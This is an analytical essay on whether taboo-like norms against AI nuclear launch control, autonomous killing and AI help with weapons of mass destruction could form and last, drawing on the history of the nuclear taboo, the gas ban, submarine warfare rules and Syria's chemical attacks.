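# Whether taboo-like norms against particular AI uses could form and endure

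## What is a taboo on a weapon, and how does it differ from a treaty or a habit?

A taboo on a weapon is a prohibition so strong that the people who could use the weapon seldom even consider whether to use it. The standard example is the taboo on nuclear weapons. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since, though nine states now have them and some of those states have lost wars to enemies who could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Narrower prohibitions apply to poison gas and lasers designed to blind. Political scientists have argued for decades over what this restraint consists of and what to call it.

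Three uses of artificial intelligence (AI) are candidates for a taboo. One is AI control of nuclear launch, in which a machine decides whether to fire, or makes so much of the decision that the human part is a formality. Another is autonomous killing by weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The third is AI help in making weapons of mass destruction, where the worry is that a system could enable someone to produce a pathogen or nerve agent they could not have made with other tools. Whether governments, armies and companies could come to shun any of these uses depends partly on what a taboo is, and people use the word loosely.

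### Norm, stigma, tradition and taboo

Scholars use several overlapping terms for this kind of restraint. All of them are distinct from law and from deterrence, which is restraint out of fear of retaliation.

A *norm*, the broadest of these terms, is a shared expectation about how actors of a given kind ought to behave, whether or not it is written into law. The "ought" separates a norm from a regularity in behaviour. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, point out that people recognise a breach by the disapproval that follows it. Nuclear testing shows that a norm can hold before a treaty takes effect. The treaty banning all nuclear tests dates from 1996 and had still not entered into force in 2015. That year Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, observed that only North Korea had disregarded the norm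 this century. Deterrence explains this restraint poorly, because a country is unlikely to provoke nuclear retaliation by testing a weapon under its own desert.

*Stigma* is the social disgrace that attaches to a weapon or practice and to those who use it. In November 1950, with American troops fighting in Korea, a State Department officer warned that an atomic attack could achieve the same result as conventional bombing but have a vastly different effect on world opinion, because the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster". *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) quotes the memo. No law prohibited such an attack, and American leaders at the time thought the Soviet Union would not risk a global war, but the officer was still worried about the disgrace of using the bomb.

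A *tradition of non-use* is a record of restraint kept up by precedent, reputation and self-interest, without the moral force of a taboo. President Johnson appealed to one in September 1964 when he said that for "19 peril-filled years" no nation had used nuclear weapons against another. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) interpreted this as meaning that the nuclear powers had invested nineteen years in non-use, and that whoever used the weapons next would throw that investment away. No nation had signed a treaty against using them, and the argument applied equally to using them against an enemy that had none.

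A *taboo* is stronger than any of these. It is a prohibition whose breach people widely see as abhorrent, so they rarely consider the option on its merits. In Tannenwald's account, Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, encountered one in 1965 when he described some hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. Each would use a small nuclear explosion just to propel metal projectiles, so the target would suffer only conventional effects. In one version, the explosion took place inside the United States. The planners found the engineering interesting but opposed every variant. Cohen concluded that neither the damage nor the enemy's reply mattered to them, and that they could not accept setting off a nuclear explosive in anger at all.

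### Taboo or tradition?

Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as a "de facto prohibition" on using nuclear weapons, which *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) narrows to using them first. In both articles she insists that the taboo is the belief about the behaviour, not the behaviour itself. Evidence for a taboo therefore has to come from what people say and think, because eighty years without a nuclear attack do not prove that one exists.

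She acknowledges that the word fits badly in some respects. The prohibition is not a legal one, and it does not stop states from owning the weapon or rehearsing its use, whereas a Hindu who observes the taboo on beef does not keep a supply of it. In the word's favour, she cites the clear line between use and non-use, the expectation that crossing it would have awful consequences, and leaders' own use of the word "taboo" since the early 1950s. That last point is weaker than it looks, because the official who used the word most memorably, Eisenhower's secretary of state John Foster Dulles, was describing something he wanted to get rid of. His remark shows that he felt constrained, but hardly that he found using the bomb unthinkable.

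The main rival account comes from T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Paul (2009) describes non-use as an "accustomed obligation", an informal norm that grew out of the weapon's horrendous effects and the harm that using it would do to a state's reputation. These led nuclear states to deter themselves, and each decision to hold back became a reason for the next one. He contrasts this with real social taboos, such as those on incest and cannibalism, where people barely discuss the act, react to it with horror and treat the offender as a psychopath. Nuclear-armed states publish doctrines for nuclear use, and their leaders have considered it in crises. In *Taboo or tradition?*, Paul (2010) argues that a tradition can change under enough pressure, and he thought that American, Russian, British and French policy was already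 widening the conditions for use.

What would each account lead us to expect from a leader who is losing a war against an enemy without nuclear weapons, and whose generals have found suitable targets?

A leader who weighs only material consequences asks about escalation, stockpiles and the chance of success, and uses the weapon if the answers are good. Under a tradition, the leader also asks what allies will say, what precedent use would set, and who will do it next. These concerns are usually enough to prevent use, but a sufficiently desperate leader goes ahead. Under a taboo, no such deliberation takes place. Anyone who raises the idea gets a cold reception, and any reason given has nothing to do with consequences. John Sununu, White House chief of staff during the 1991 Gulf War, reportedly answered a question about tactical nuclear weapons with "we just don't do things like that." The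 Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* (2015) distinguishes a taboo, which makes use unthinkable, from a tradition, under which use is thinkable but violates a valued pattern.

In the spring of 1953, Eisenhower's National Security Council discussed using nuclear weapons seven times, and in May it approved a contingency plan for atomic attacks on China. People don't plan like this for something they consider taboo. Fifteen years later, with the Vietnam War going badly, elder statesmen meeting Johnson's officials responded as people do to a taboo, dismissing atomic weapons as "unthinkable" with no evident discussion.

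Some cases fall in between. Tannenwald allows that a taboo can work "instrumentally", by constraining a leader through other people's convictions, and she gives Richard Nixon as an example. He probably did not think nuclear use was wrong, but he knew that the public and much of his own bureaucracy did. Paul would attribute that restraint to concern for reputation. The two scholars are describing much the same thing in Nixon's case, but the choice of label matters because it bears on how long the restraint will last. A leader who holds back only because others would be appalled has no reason to do so if they cannot find out. Tannenwald sees little reason to think Nixon would have refrained if he could have used tactical nuclear weapons in secret. Scholars also dispute how much of the overall record either account explains, and how much reflects a simple lack of military need.

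### How a norm takes hold

Someone has to persuade people that a weapon is unclean. Finnemore and Sikkink divide this process into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation.

While a norm is emerging, norm entrepreneurs (people or groups who campaign for it) try to convince a critical mass of states to adopt it. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker shaken by what he saw at the battle of Solferino in 1859, campaigned for the wounded and medical staff to be treated as neutral, and helped found what became the Red Cross to continue this work. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and they always compete with older norms. Dunant, for example, had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured doctors as spoils of war.

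If enough states adopt the norm, it passes a tipping point and cascades. Governments then adopt it without much pressure at home, because other governments praise those that conform and censure those that do not, and because leaders want to belong and to be well thought of. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty countries, then spread to about forty-eight more in the next two decades. Support for a ban on landmines grew far faster. About sixty states backed a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 had signed the treaty by the end of that year.

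Internalisation comes last. People stop debating the norm, learn it through professional training and habit, and comply almost automatically. For example, few people now argue about whether armies may shoot medics.

Not every campaign for a norm reaches a tipping point. Many of the activists who won the vote for women also campaigned against alcohol, and that campaign never reached one. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that tipping rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted the norm, but they admit that no one has a theory of why it happens when it does. They add that some states are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For a weapon that few countries possess, those countries matter more than the share of all states that have adopted the norm.

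Tannenwald writes that grassroots movements, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons did much to stigmatise them, despite long and vocal resistance from the United States, the state whose position mattered most. The United States never endorsed a ban on their use, but its officials still came to accept much of the stigma.

### What a treaty adds

International law does not prohibit nuclear weapons for the states that have them, though people often speak as if it banned them the way it bans gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the use of chemical weapons in war, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also outlawed making and keeping them. A 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with protocols on particular weapons, banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness before such lasers had any established place in war.

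The nuclear-armed states have accepted no general legal ban on nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 stops most countries from acquiring the bomb, but it lets five keep theirs pending disarmament. A newer treaty, in force since January 2021, outlaws nuclear weapons entirely, but *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* (MacDonald, 2022) notes that no state possessing them had signed it. In 1996 the World Court found nuclear use "generally" unlawful but could not reach a definite conclusion about use by a state whose survival was at stake. The other limits are nuclear-weapon-free zones, arms control agreements and political pledges not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the 1968 treaty.

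A strong prohibition can exist without a treaty, but a treaty helps. It defines what counts as a violation and gives states a procedure for responding together. Finnemore and Sikkink credit the written rules on chemical and biological weapons with making possible the near-universal sanctions on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War and the intrusive inspections that accompanied them. The unwritten norm against using nuclear weapons has no comparable rules or procedure. If a state broke it, MacDonald observes, other states would have to improvise a punishment that didn't make the war worse.

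A taboo involves revulsion, which signing a treaty cannot create. Paul notes the irony that states have given the norms against chemical and biological weapons far more legal backing than the nuclear norm, yet have violated them more often. The comparison is rough, since many more governments have had access to gas than to nuclear weapons, but it counts against the idea that a stigma is just an incomplete form of a legal ban. An unwritten prohibition may even be harder to repeal than a written one. In October 1953 Eisenhower approved a policy document stating that the United States would treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions", but the inhibition against using them survived. Schelling's explanation is that tacit conventions exist in people's minds, and a government cannot withdraw from them by announcing that it has.

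### Signs that a taboo has formed

If the taboo is a belief, an observer needs some outward marks of it. Three are usable, and each can mislead.

One sign of a taboo is that people don't consider using the weapon. Schelling could not recall any public discussion of whether the Soviet Union might use nuclear weapons to escape defeat in Afghanistan, and he thought the idea would not have occurred to anyone. But people also don't discuss weapons that are merely useless. The evidence is stronger when soldiers see a use for the weapon and are still refused, as in early 1968, when General Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options for the besieged base at Khe Sanh and Washington shut it down for fear of a leak. Tannenwald suggests also looking at who has to justify their position. In 1945 it was the few officials who had doubts about dropping the bomb, but by 1991 it was the few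 people who publicly proposed using one, and others dismissed them as cranks.

Those who breach the norm deny doing so or make excuses. The United States refused to join the landmine ban but kept explaining why it needed mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink treat such explanations as evidence of a norm, because without one there would be nothing to explain. An excuse is weaker evidence than a denial, since the person offering it still hopes that some audience will accept it. Open endorsement of the weapon's use is evidence against a taboo. In March 1955, Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets as one would use a bullet, which shows that a president could contest the norm in public at that time.

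When a weapon is taboo, third parties punish its use. Protests from the victim and its allies prove little. A penalty is better evidence when it comes from a state that was not harmed and would rather keep trading with the offender. The prohibition on nuclear weapons has the best claim to being called a taboo, but it lacks this evidence because no one has used them since the taboo formed.

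## Was it stigma or low military value that kept past weapons unused?

Many people who study war think that most weapons that went unused had little military value. In their view, states give up weapons that work poorly, that they can replace, or that an enemy would use against their troops in return, and describe the choice in moral terms afterwards. If they are right, disgust at a military use of AI will do little to stop an army that finds it useful.

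### The realist case

Realist scholars of international relations explain states' behavior by their interest in power and security. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, a legal study that draws on past weapon bans, Crootof (2015) quotes a 1928 statement of this position by M. W. Royse, who had reviewed what the Hague peace conference outlawed. The delegates condemned expanding bullets and free balloons, which Royse thought inefficient or useless, but kept high-explosive shells, shrapnel, mines and torpedoes. Royse concluded that the more efficient a weapon is, the less likely the laws of war are to restrict it.

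The history of the balloon ban supports his view. In 1899 states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. By the time they renewed the ban in 1907, aeroplanes had been invented, and France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal, as Watts (2015) notes in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*. A month into the First World War, a German airship bombed Liège.

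Even the best counterexample fits the realists' explanation. Japan almost entirely gave up firearms for about 250 years, after its feudal lords had used them in large numbers. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, point out that the Tokugawa government, which took power in 1603, faced no serious foreign threat and hardly any domestic one, so there were no battles in which guns would have helped. Henry VIII of England had similarly restricted guns to the rich in 1523, but he reversed the policy twenty years later, when he went to war with France.

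Fear of reprisal is another reason for restraint. Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any German they caught with one. Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status makes almost no difference to whether states keep it. They argue that armies hold back in wartime because of what the enemy might do in return.

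### The normative case

In their 1996 essay *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald accept that leaders fear retaliation, but ask why that fear restrains them from using some weapons and not others. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany burned each other's cities and sank each other's merchant ships even though retaliation was nearly certain. Yet fear of retaliation did keep them from using gas. People already saw using gas as crossing a momentous line, and retaliation cannot explain how they came to see it that way.

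Price and Tannenwald also list wars in which the enemy could not have retaliated in kind, such as Korea and the French war in Indochina. American forces did not use gas against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective. Price and Tannenwald say there was no threat of retaliation. That slightly overstates the case, since Japan had gas and had used it in China, but by then Japan was badly placed to retaliate.

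Their most interesting claim is that stigma can make a weapon impractical before any leader has to decide whether to use it. An army that regards a weapon as disreputable tends not to train with it or include it in its plans, so when war comes, the generals correctly report that the weapon is impractical. A historian who then attributes the restraint to low military value overlooks the stigma that produced that low value. Wartime records alone cannot show which explanation is right, because they show only that the army was unready.

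### How gas came to be singled out

Richard Price, who wrote the standard history of the chemical weapons taboo, thinks it owes a great deal to luck. Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, traces it to a much older taboo on poison, which military manuals treated as a criminal's weapon, not a soldier's, because it is treacherous and invisible. But that older taboo had not stopped the armies of the First World War from using gas.

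The Hague delegates of 1899 banned shells filled with asphyxiating gas before anyone had made one, and they agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas to the enemy trenches. Germany argued that the ban covered only projectiles, and that gas was no crueller than blowing men up with howitzers. The British used chlorine themselves within months. Despite the horror it caused, gas accounted for about 90,000 of the war's 17 million deaths, and soldiers with masks could protect themselves against it better than against most new weapons.

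After the First World War, people who wanted more gas weapons did the most to frighten the public about them. Chemical manufacturers in the United States and Britain wanted tariffs, and the chemical warfare departments wanted to survive, so both spread wild accounts of what gas would do in the next war. Opponents of gas told the same stories, so hardly anyone was left to describe it as an ordinary and somewhat overrated weapon.

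At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon, except that its use against cities and other large groups of civilians should be forbidden. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, ignored this advice and proposed an absolute ban on first use. The delegates agreed because they thought the ban restated earlier treaties. The Washington treaty never took effect, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 adopted its clause on gas. Each ban cited the previous one as its justification, and people forgot how casually the series had begun.

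People continued to argue for a while about whether gas was cruel. US Senator David Reed complained that the Protocol would force soldiers to bayonet or machine-gun enemies whom gas would only have blinded for an hour. Iraq did not argue in the 1980s that gas was more humane. It denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and then claimed self-defence. Price and Tannenwald take the disappearance of Reed's argument as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger.

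In a 2013 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, *taboo or not taboo 2*, Price says he does not believe that gas is necessarily a worse way to die, but he still thinks the taboo is worth keeping. In *Rules of Engagement*, from the history programme BackStory, he attributes much of the taboo to the passage of time, because the longer gas went unused, the more people believed that nobody should ever use it, while they got used to pictures of bombed cities. If he is right, a use of AI could become taboo without being uniquely horrible, but someone would have to set it apart from other uses, and it would then have to stay mostly unused for long enough.

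### Why armies did not gas each other in Europe

Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas during the Second World War. Apart from a few isolated incidents in Poland, nobody used it on Europe's battlefields, even though the war destroyed whole cities. Historians usually give three reasons: the two sides had threatened each other with retaliation, governments and the public found gas abhorrent, and the armed forces were not ready to use it. They disagree about how much each mattered.

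Scharre and Lamberth think the threat of retaliation and low military value mattered more than stigma. Treaties against gas existed before both world wars, they reason, so a treaty cannot explain why armies used it in the first and not the second. The difference was that generals knew more. In 1915 they hoped gas would break the stalemate, but by 1939 they knew that it would not and that the enemy would retaliate. Britain's plans for resisting a German invasion fit this account. It intended to use high explosive against troops landing on the beaches, because it thought that would work better, and to keep gas for captured ports, where the dockworkers would have no protection. If a taboo had ruled out gas, Britain would not have been choosing targets for it. Germany was murdering people in gas chambers, so moral revulsion can hardly explain why it did not use gas at the front.

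Price and Tannenwald can reply that a country may stockpile gas without being ready to use it. Legal and moral opposition between the wars had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon, so that opposition helped create the practical obstacle. They also point to a double standard. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36 and argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation, which suggests that the norm protected only some people. But Ethiopia could not have retaliated with gas, and neither could China when Japan used it there. A realist would have predicted both attacks, so they are not evidence for one account over the other.

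Fear of retaliation and the modest military value of gas seem to better explain governments' decisions about it between 1939 and 1945. Stigma better explains why they treated using gas as a momentous decision when burning cities had become routine. After 1945 stigma mattered more, because restraint that had begun partly as convenience had set a precedent. People could now argue that if the great powers had not used gas even in a total war, perhaps civilised countries did not use it.

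### What precise nuclear weapons would change

So far "interest" and "stigma" have each stood for a single cause. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, argue that each covers separate mechanisms, which can push in opposite directions. Within interest, they distinguish cost from credibility, which survey experiments on public support for nuclear strikes tend to combine. Within morality, they distinguish settled norms from contested ones, and they criticize the same experiments for looking only at settled norms. These differences were easy to miss while huge, inaccurate weapons dominated the arsenals, but they become clear with small, accurate ones.

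The main American land-based missile, the Minuteman III, has a yield of 300 kilotons, and about half of those fired would land within 120 to 200 metres of the target. The newer B61-12 bomb can be set as low as 0.3 kilotons and may be accurate to less than five metres. By one estimate, an American strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people if it used Minuteman missiles, but as few as 700 if it used precise low-yield weapons, assuming the bombs burst in the air and produce little fallout.

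If leaders hold back because they fear the damage of a nuclear war, more precise nuclear weapons make use more likely by making the damage to both sides look bearable. James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, said in 2017 that precision might well make the weapons more usable.

*Credibility* supports the opposite conclusion. A threat deters only if the enemy believes it, and critics of Eisenhower's policy of massive retaliation complained that it left him a choice between surrender and suicide in a crisis. The threat of a small, accurate strike is easier to believe, so it gives an enemy more reason to avoid provoking one. But a weapon accurate enough to destroy the other side's whole arsenal gives both sides a reason to shoot first.

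*Settled norms* are norms that people have internalised. A taboo on nuclear weapons as such is one example, and it covers even small, precise ones. The rule against killing civilians is another, but it concerns harm, so a bomb that kills few civilians may satisfy it.

With *contested norms*, the outcome depends on who wins the argument over which rule applies. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons condemns nuclear weapons as indiscriminate. An advocate of precise bombs can agree, then say that the new ones are different. When America's Catholic bishops denounced deterrence in the 1980s for relying on mass slaughter, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter answered that morality was a reason to build more accurate nuclear weapons. Drones weakened the norm against assassination in a similar way, once governments could describe a strike on one person as self-defence that spared bystanders.

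Contestation is the most realistic of these mechanisms but the least useful for forecasting, because almost any outcome is compatible with it. In Larkin and Goddard (2025), *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, Goddard says that nobody knows what the future of non-use will be. The contestation argument does imply, though, that a stigma based on the harm a weapon does is vulnerable to engineers who can reduce that harm.

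### What makes a weapon bannable?

Lawyers and defence analysts have asked which weapons states have agreed to restrict and what those weapons had in common. The qualities that make a weapon easier to ban plausibly also help a taboo against it, though a ban is not the same as a taboo. Watts lists six factors that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate, and Crootof lists eight traits of successful bans. Scharre and Lamberth sort their criteria into whether control is desirable (a weapon's military value set against its horribleness) and whether it is feasible.

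| Consideration | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Effectiveness: access to the enemy, power to win | Ineffective weapons are easier to ban | Military value, the most important factor in desirability |
| Substitutes | Not separate | Other means to the same end | Part of military value |
| Kind of harm | Medical compatibility: wounds that defeat normal treatment invite regulation | Unnecessary suffering; indiscriminate effects | Horribleness: cruel or indiscriminate effects |
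| Threat to the existing order | Disruptiveness: bans usually fail | Not listed | Part of horribleness: makes control more desirable |
| Newness and spread | Novelty (mixed record); wide deployment brings resistance | Not separate | New weapons are easier to ban in some ways, harder in others |
| Earlier rules | Not listed | Prior regulation | Success builds on earlier success |
| Public feeling | Notoriety | Public concern and civil society | Not a separate criterion |
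| Clarity | Not listed | Clear, narrow prohibition | Clear, simple limits |
| Compliance | Not listed | Visible breaches, as part of clarity | Ability to comply and to verify |
| States involved | Not listed | Commitment, above all from states that matter | How many states must agree, and which |

All three treat military value as a leading factor. Crootof does not rank her traits, but she finds that most failed bans targeted highly effective weapons that nothing else could replace. All three also agree that the type of injury matters, though Crootof doubts that calling a weapon cruel has much effect by itself, because campaigners say it about nearly every weapon.

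The lists differ less on disruptive weapons than they seem to. Watts observes that rulers often try to ban weapons that threaten their position and nearly always fail, as the medieval Church did with the crossbow. Scharre and Lamberth count the same threat as a reason for wanting control, which is consistent with Watts's observation that attempts at control usually fail.

The evidence for all this is thin. Crootof derives her eight traits from nine kinds of weapon or warfare. Watts surveys about a dozen, most of them the same as hers. Scharre and Lamberth's historical table has more than forty entries, but seven of them cover poison and gas, and others cover things like weapons on the moon, which no army urgently wanted to deploy. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) later merged her list with Watts's into twelve conditions, about as many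 as there are independent cases. With so few cases, a list that fits the past well can still be wrong about the next weapon.

Worse, the lists differ on gas, the most important case. Watts thinks it never offered enough military advantage to count as effective, so for him the ban confirms the rule. Crootof thinks gas had proved useful in many situations and treats the ban as an exception. Scharre and Lamberth see real value in it, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, but say that the suffering and the fear of reprisal outweighed this. If experts still can't agree, after a century of study, on whether gas was useful, their verdicts on the usefulness of new AI systems deserve some caution.

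*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of how AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises, raises the possibility that survivorship bias also affects the nuclear record. We can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use, so the prohibition may look strong because it has never been under enough pressure to break.

### What the explanations predict for AI

Military value differs so much among the three uses of AI that the realist and normative accounts diverge sharply on only one of them.

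Letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons would save a few minutes but risk starting a war by mistake. Most governments have little reason to want that, so a realist would expect them to keep people in charge even without stigma. The exception would be a state that fears losing its leaders or its missiles to a first strike, because automatic retaliation would make its threats more credible. If there were a real taboo, even this state would refuse. Other countries probably could not see what role AI played inside a command system, so the threat of reprisal would do little to support the norm.

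The accounts diverge on autonomous killing. A weapon that reacts faster than a person can, or fights where a person could not survive, is very useful to an army. Realists predict that states will ban only the versions they don't want. Crootof found that only one of her twelve conditions, the strength of the campaign, favoured a ban. The history of gas is more encouraging, because campaigners and politicians managed to stigmatise a weapon that had some military use and was arguably no crueller than the alternatives. But gas then went largely unused for long periods, and a norm against autonomous weapons would not have that advantage if they were in regular service. Makers of autonomous weapons can also borrow the argument for precise nuclear bombs and claim that their machines kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do. That claim could weaken a norm based on civilian deaths, but not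 one based on the wrongness of letting a machine decide to kill.

Predictions about AI help in making weapons of mass destruction depend on who is asking for it. Most states have already renounced chemical and biological weapons, and an AI company gains almost nothing from a customer who wants a nerve agent. Low value and inherited disgust at poison both predict restraint from these states and companies. The two explanations make different predictions when restraint becomes expensive. Much of the same knowledge is useful for vaccines and medicines, so a company that refuses too many questions may lose paying customers to a rival, and a realist would expect it to refuse fewer as competition grows. Neither explanation predicts restraint from a terrorist group, which offers no obvious target for reprisal and may want to cause horror.

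### How to tell the explanations apart

Restraint in using AI for nuclear launch or for help with nerve agents will therefore be weak evidence of stigma while actors have so little to gain from these uses. Better evidence would come from cases where actors stand to gain from a stigmatized use.

One such case is a rise in military value. The ban on bombing from balloons did not last once better aircraft arrived. If AI became demonstrably better than officers at judging whether a missile warning was real, and governments still refused to let it order a launch, low military value would no longer explain the refusal, though fear of a rare catastrophic error might.

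It would also be evidence of stigma if a military held back where the enemy could not retaliate in kind and no civilian was at risk. For example, using an autonomous weapon against a warship in an empty ocean breaks no rule about protecting civilians, and an enemy without such weapons could not respond with its own. A military that had a working weapon of this sort and still refused to use it would be acting much like the State Department planners who rejected nuclear devices with only conventional effects.

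The hardest possibility to rule out is that stigma caused the low military value. The order of events is better evidence on this than people's opinions. An army that calls a weapon immoral only after testing it and finding it lacking is using morality to justify a convenient choice, but an army that refuses to test it has some other reason. The experts at the Washington Conference saw no military reason to treat gas differently from other weapons, but Hughes did so anyway, nearly two decades before European armies turned out to be unprepared for gas warfare.

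## What happens to a red line once it has been crossed?

Gas and submarines both came out of the First World War with terrible reputations. The treaty that delegates agreed at Washington in 1922 included Hughes's ban on gas and forbade submarines to sink merchant ships without first getting the people on board to safety. When Britain and Germany went to war again in 1939, they kept to the ban on gas, but a German captain broke the submarine rule on the first evening of the war.

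Both of these were red lines, meaning uses or behaviours that actors declare unacceptable in all circumstances. Armies and navies crossed both between 1914 and 1918, so a breach alone does not determine whether a norm survives. The nuclear taboo cannot show what happens after a breach, because nobody has broken it, although Russia has threatened to over Ukraine.

### How the submarine rule failed

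The rule was popular. Watts reports that the American delegation at Washington received 400,000 letters and telegrams asking for limits on submarines, and 4,000 in favour of leaving them free. But the rule was hard to obey, because a submarine had to order a merchant ship to stop, search it, and let it go if there was no way to look after the crew. Submarines survive by hiding, and surfacing to search a ship exposed them to aircraft and guns. After the 1922 treaty lapsed, governments put much the same rule into a London treaty of 1930 and reaffirmed it in 1936, this time with Germany's agreement.

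Hitler at first wanted his navy to comply with limits on submarine warfare, because unrestricted sinkings had helped bring the United States into the previous war and he hoped to avoid a repetition. But on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the passenger liner *Athenia* north-west of Ireland, killing 112 people (Legro 1994, *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*). The captain, Fritz-Julius Lemp, said he had mistaken it for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. Legro finds that the ship was neither zigzagging nor unlit, and that on a clear evening Lemp was close enough to see what kind of ship it was.

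Britain assumed that the attack was deliberate and adopted defensive measures, some of which violated the spirit of the rule. German submariners then cited those measures when they asked their superiors to lift restrictions on attacks. By October 1939 Germany was largely attacking British merchant ships without restriction, and Britain began doing the same to German ships in the spring of 1940. In September 1939 a German staff officer had suggested letting captains sink darkened ships in areas where only British vessels sailed, as long as they wrote in their war diaries that they had mistaken them for warships. Witnesses at Nuremberg said the navy never issued such an order, but the suggestion shows that the officer still thought a breach had to be disguised as a mistake.

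Legro blames military culture. German submariners had trained to attack trade, while the Royal Navy looked down on that kind of warfare and trained its submarines to attack warships. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away and surfaced to order it to stop, as the rule required. A German aircraft then drove the submarine off. The *Bremen* was serving as a troopship, so *Salmon* could lawfully have torpedoed it without warning.

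This explains why Germany broke the rule first better than it explains why everyone else followed. In *Execute Against Japan*, a review of Joel Holwitt's history of the American decision, Wisecup (2010) notes that American submarine commanders had also trained under the London rule, and that many feared an enemy would hunt them down as criminals if they torpedoed merchant ships without warning. The US Navy still ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of the same history, Holwitt shows that the attack was not the only reason. Japan depended on supplies shipped by sea, and sinking merchant ships was one of the most useful things an American submarine could do.

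After the war, the victors could not enforce the rule without condemning themselves. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, had violated it, but did not base his sentence on those violations. The judgment, which the French history website PHDN reproduces, cites a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. It also cites Admiral Nimitz's statement that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

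Scharre and Lamberth think the rule failed partly because it allowed submarines in some circumstances and not others, and they suggest that a complete ban might have lasted. They may be right, but Britain proposed a complete ban in 1930 and could not get one, because submarines were too useful to the states whose consent mattered.

### Syria

In August 2012 President Obama warned that the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a red line. A year later, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States prepared to bomb Syria, then accepted a Russian proposal for Bashar al-Assad's government to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrender its chemical arsenal. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, was to supervise the surrender. Assad's government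 declared 26 sites, but the OPCW believes it left out roughly 100 more, according to i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.

The attacks continued, many of them with chlorine, which is also an ordinary industrial chemical. A joint inquiry by the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the government for a sarin attack in April 2017 and for repeated use of chlorine, and blamed the jihadist group ISIS for using mustard gas. Russia, Assad's ally, ended the inquiry with its veto in the UN Security Council. The OPCW's members responded by creating their own investigation team, which no single state could veto. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* reports that the team identified four alleged perpetrators from one air force unit but did not publish their names.

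This work was slow. The team started in June 2019, and the OPCW (2026) published its fifth report more than nine years after the attack it covered, at Kafr Zeita in October 2016. According to *Syria* (EEAS, 2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, the report found reasonable grounds to believe that a military helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine, injuring 35 people whom the investigators could name.

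Syria was punished inconsistently for using chemical weapons. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase after the sarin attack of April 2017, and a year later it bombed Syrian sites together with Britain and France after the attack on Douma. Western governments also imposed sanctions. The OPCW took away Syria's voting rights only in April 2021, nearly eight years after Ghouta, with 87 states in favour, 15 against and 34 abstaining. Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024, for reasons that had little to do with chemical weapons.

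Assad's use of gas may have weakened the taboo against chemical weapons. Scharre and Lamberth cite him in their argument about reprisals because he gassed his own people without fear of retribution. What happened to him seems unlikely to frighten the next ruler in his position, and other states may have drawn the same conclusion. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies this.

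Yet Assad's government never claimed a right to use gas. When the investigators blamed it for a chlorine attack on the town of Saraqib, it called the report fabricated and said it "categorically denies" using poison gas there or anywhere else in Syria, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. Russia supported the denials. Neither government argued, as Senator Reed had, that gas is kinder than a bayonet, and Russia's decision to stop an inquiry suggests it was not willing to defend the use of gas.

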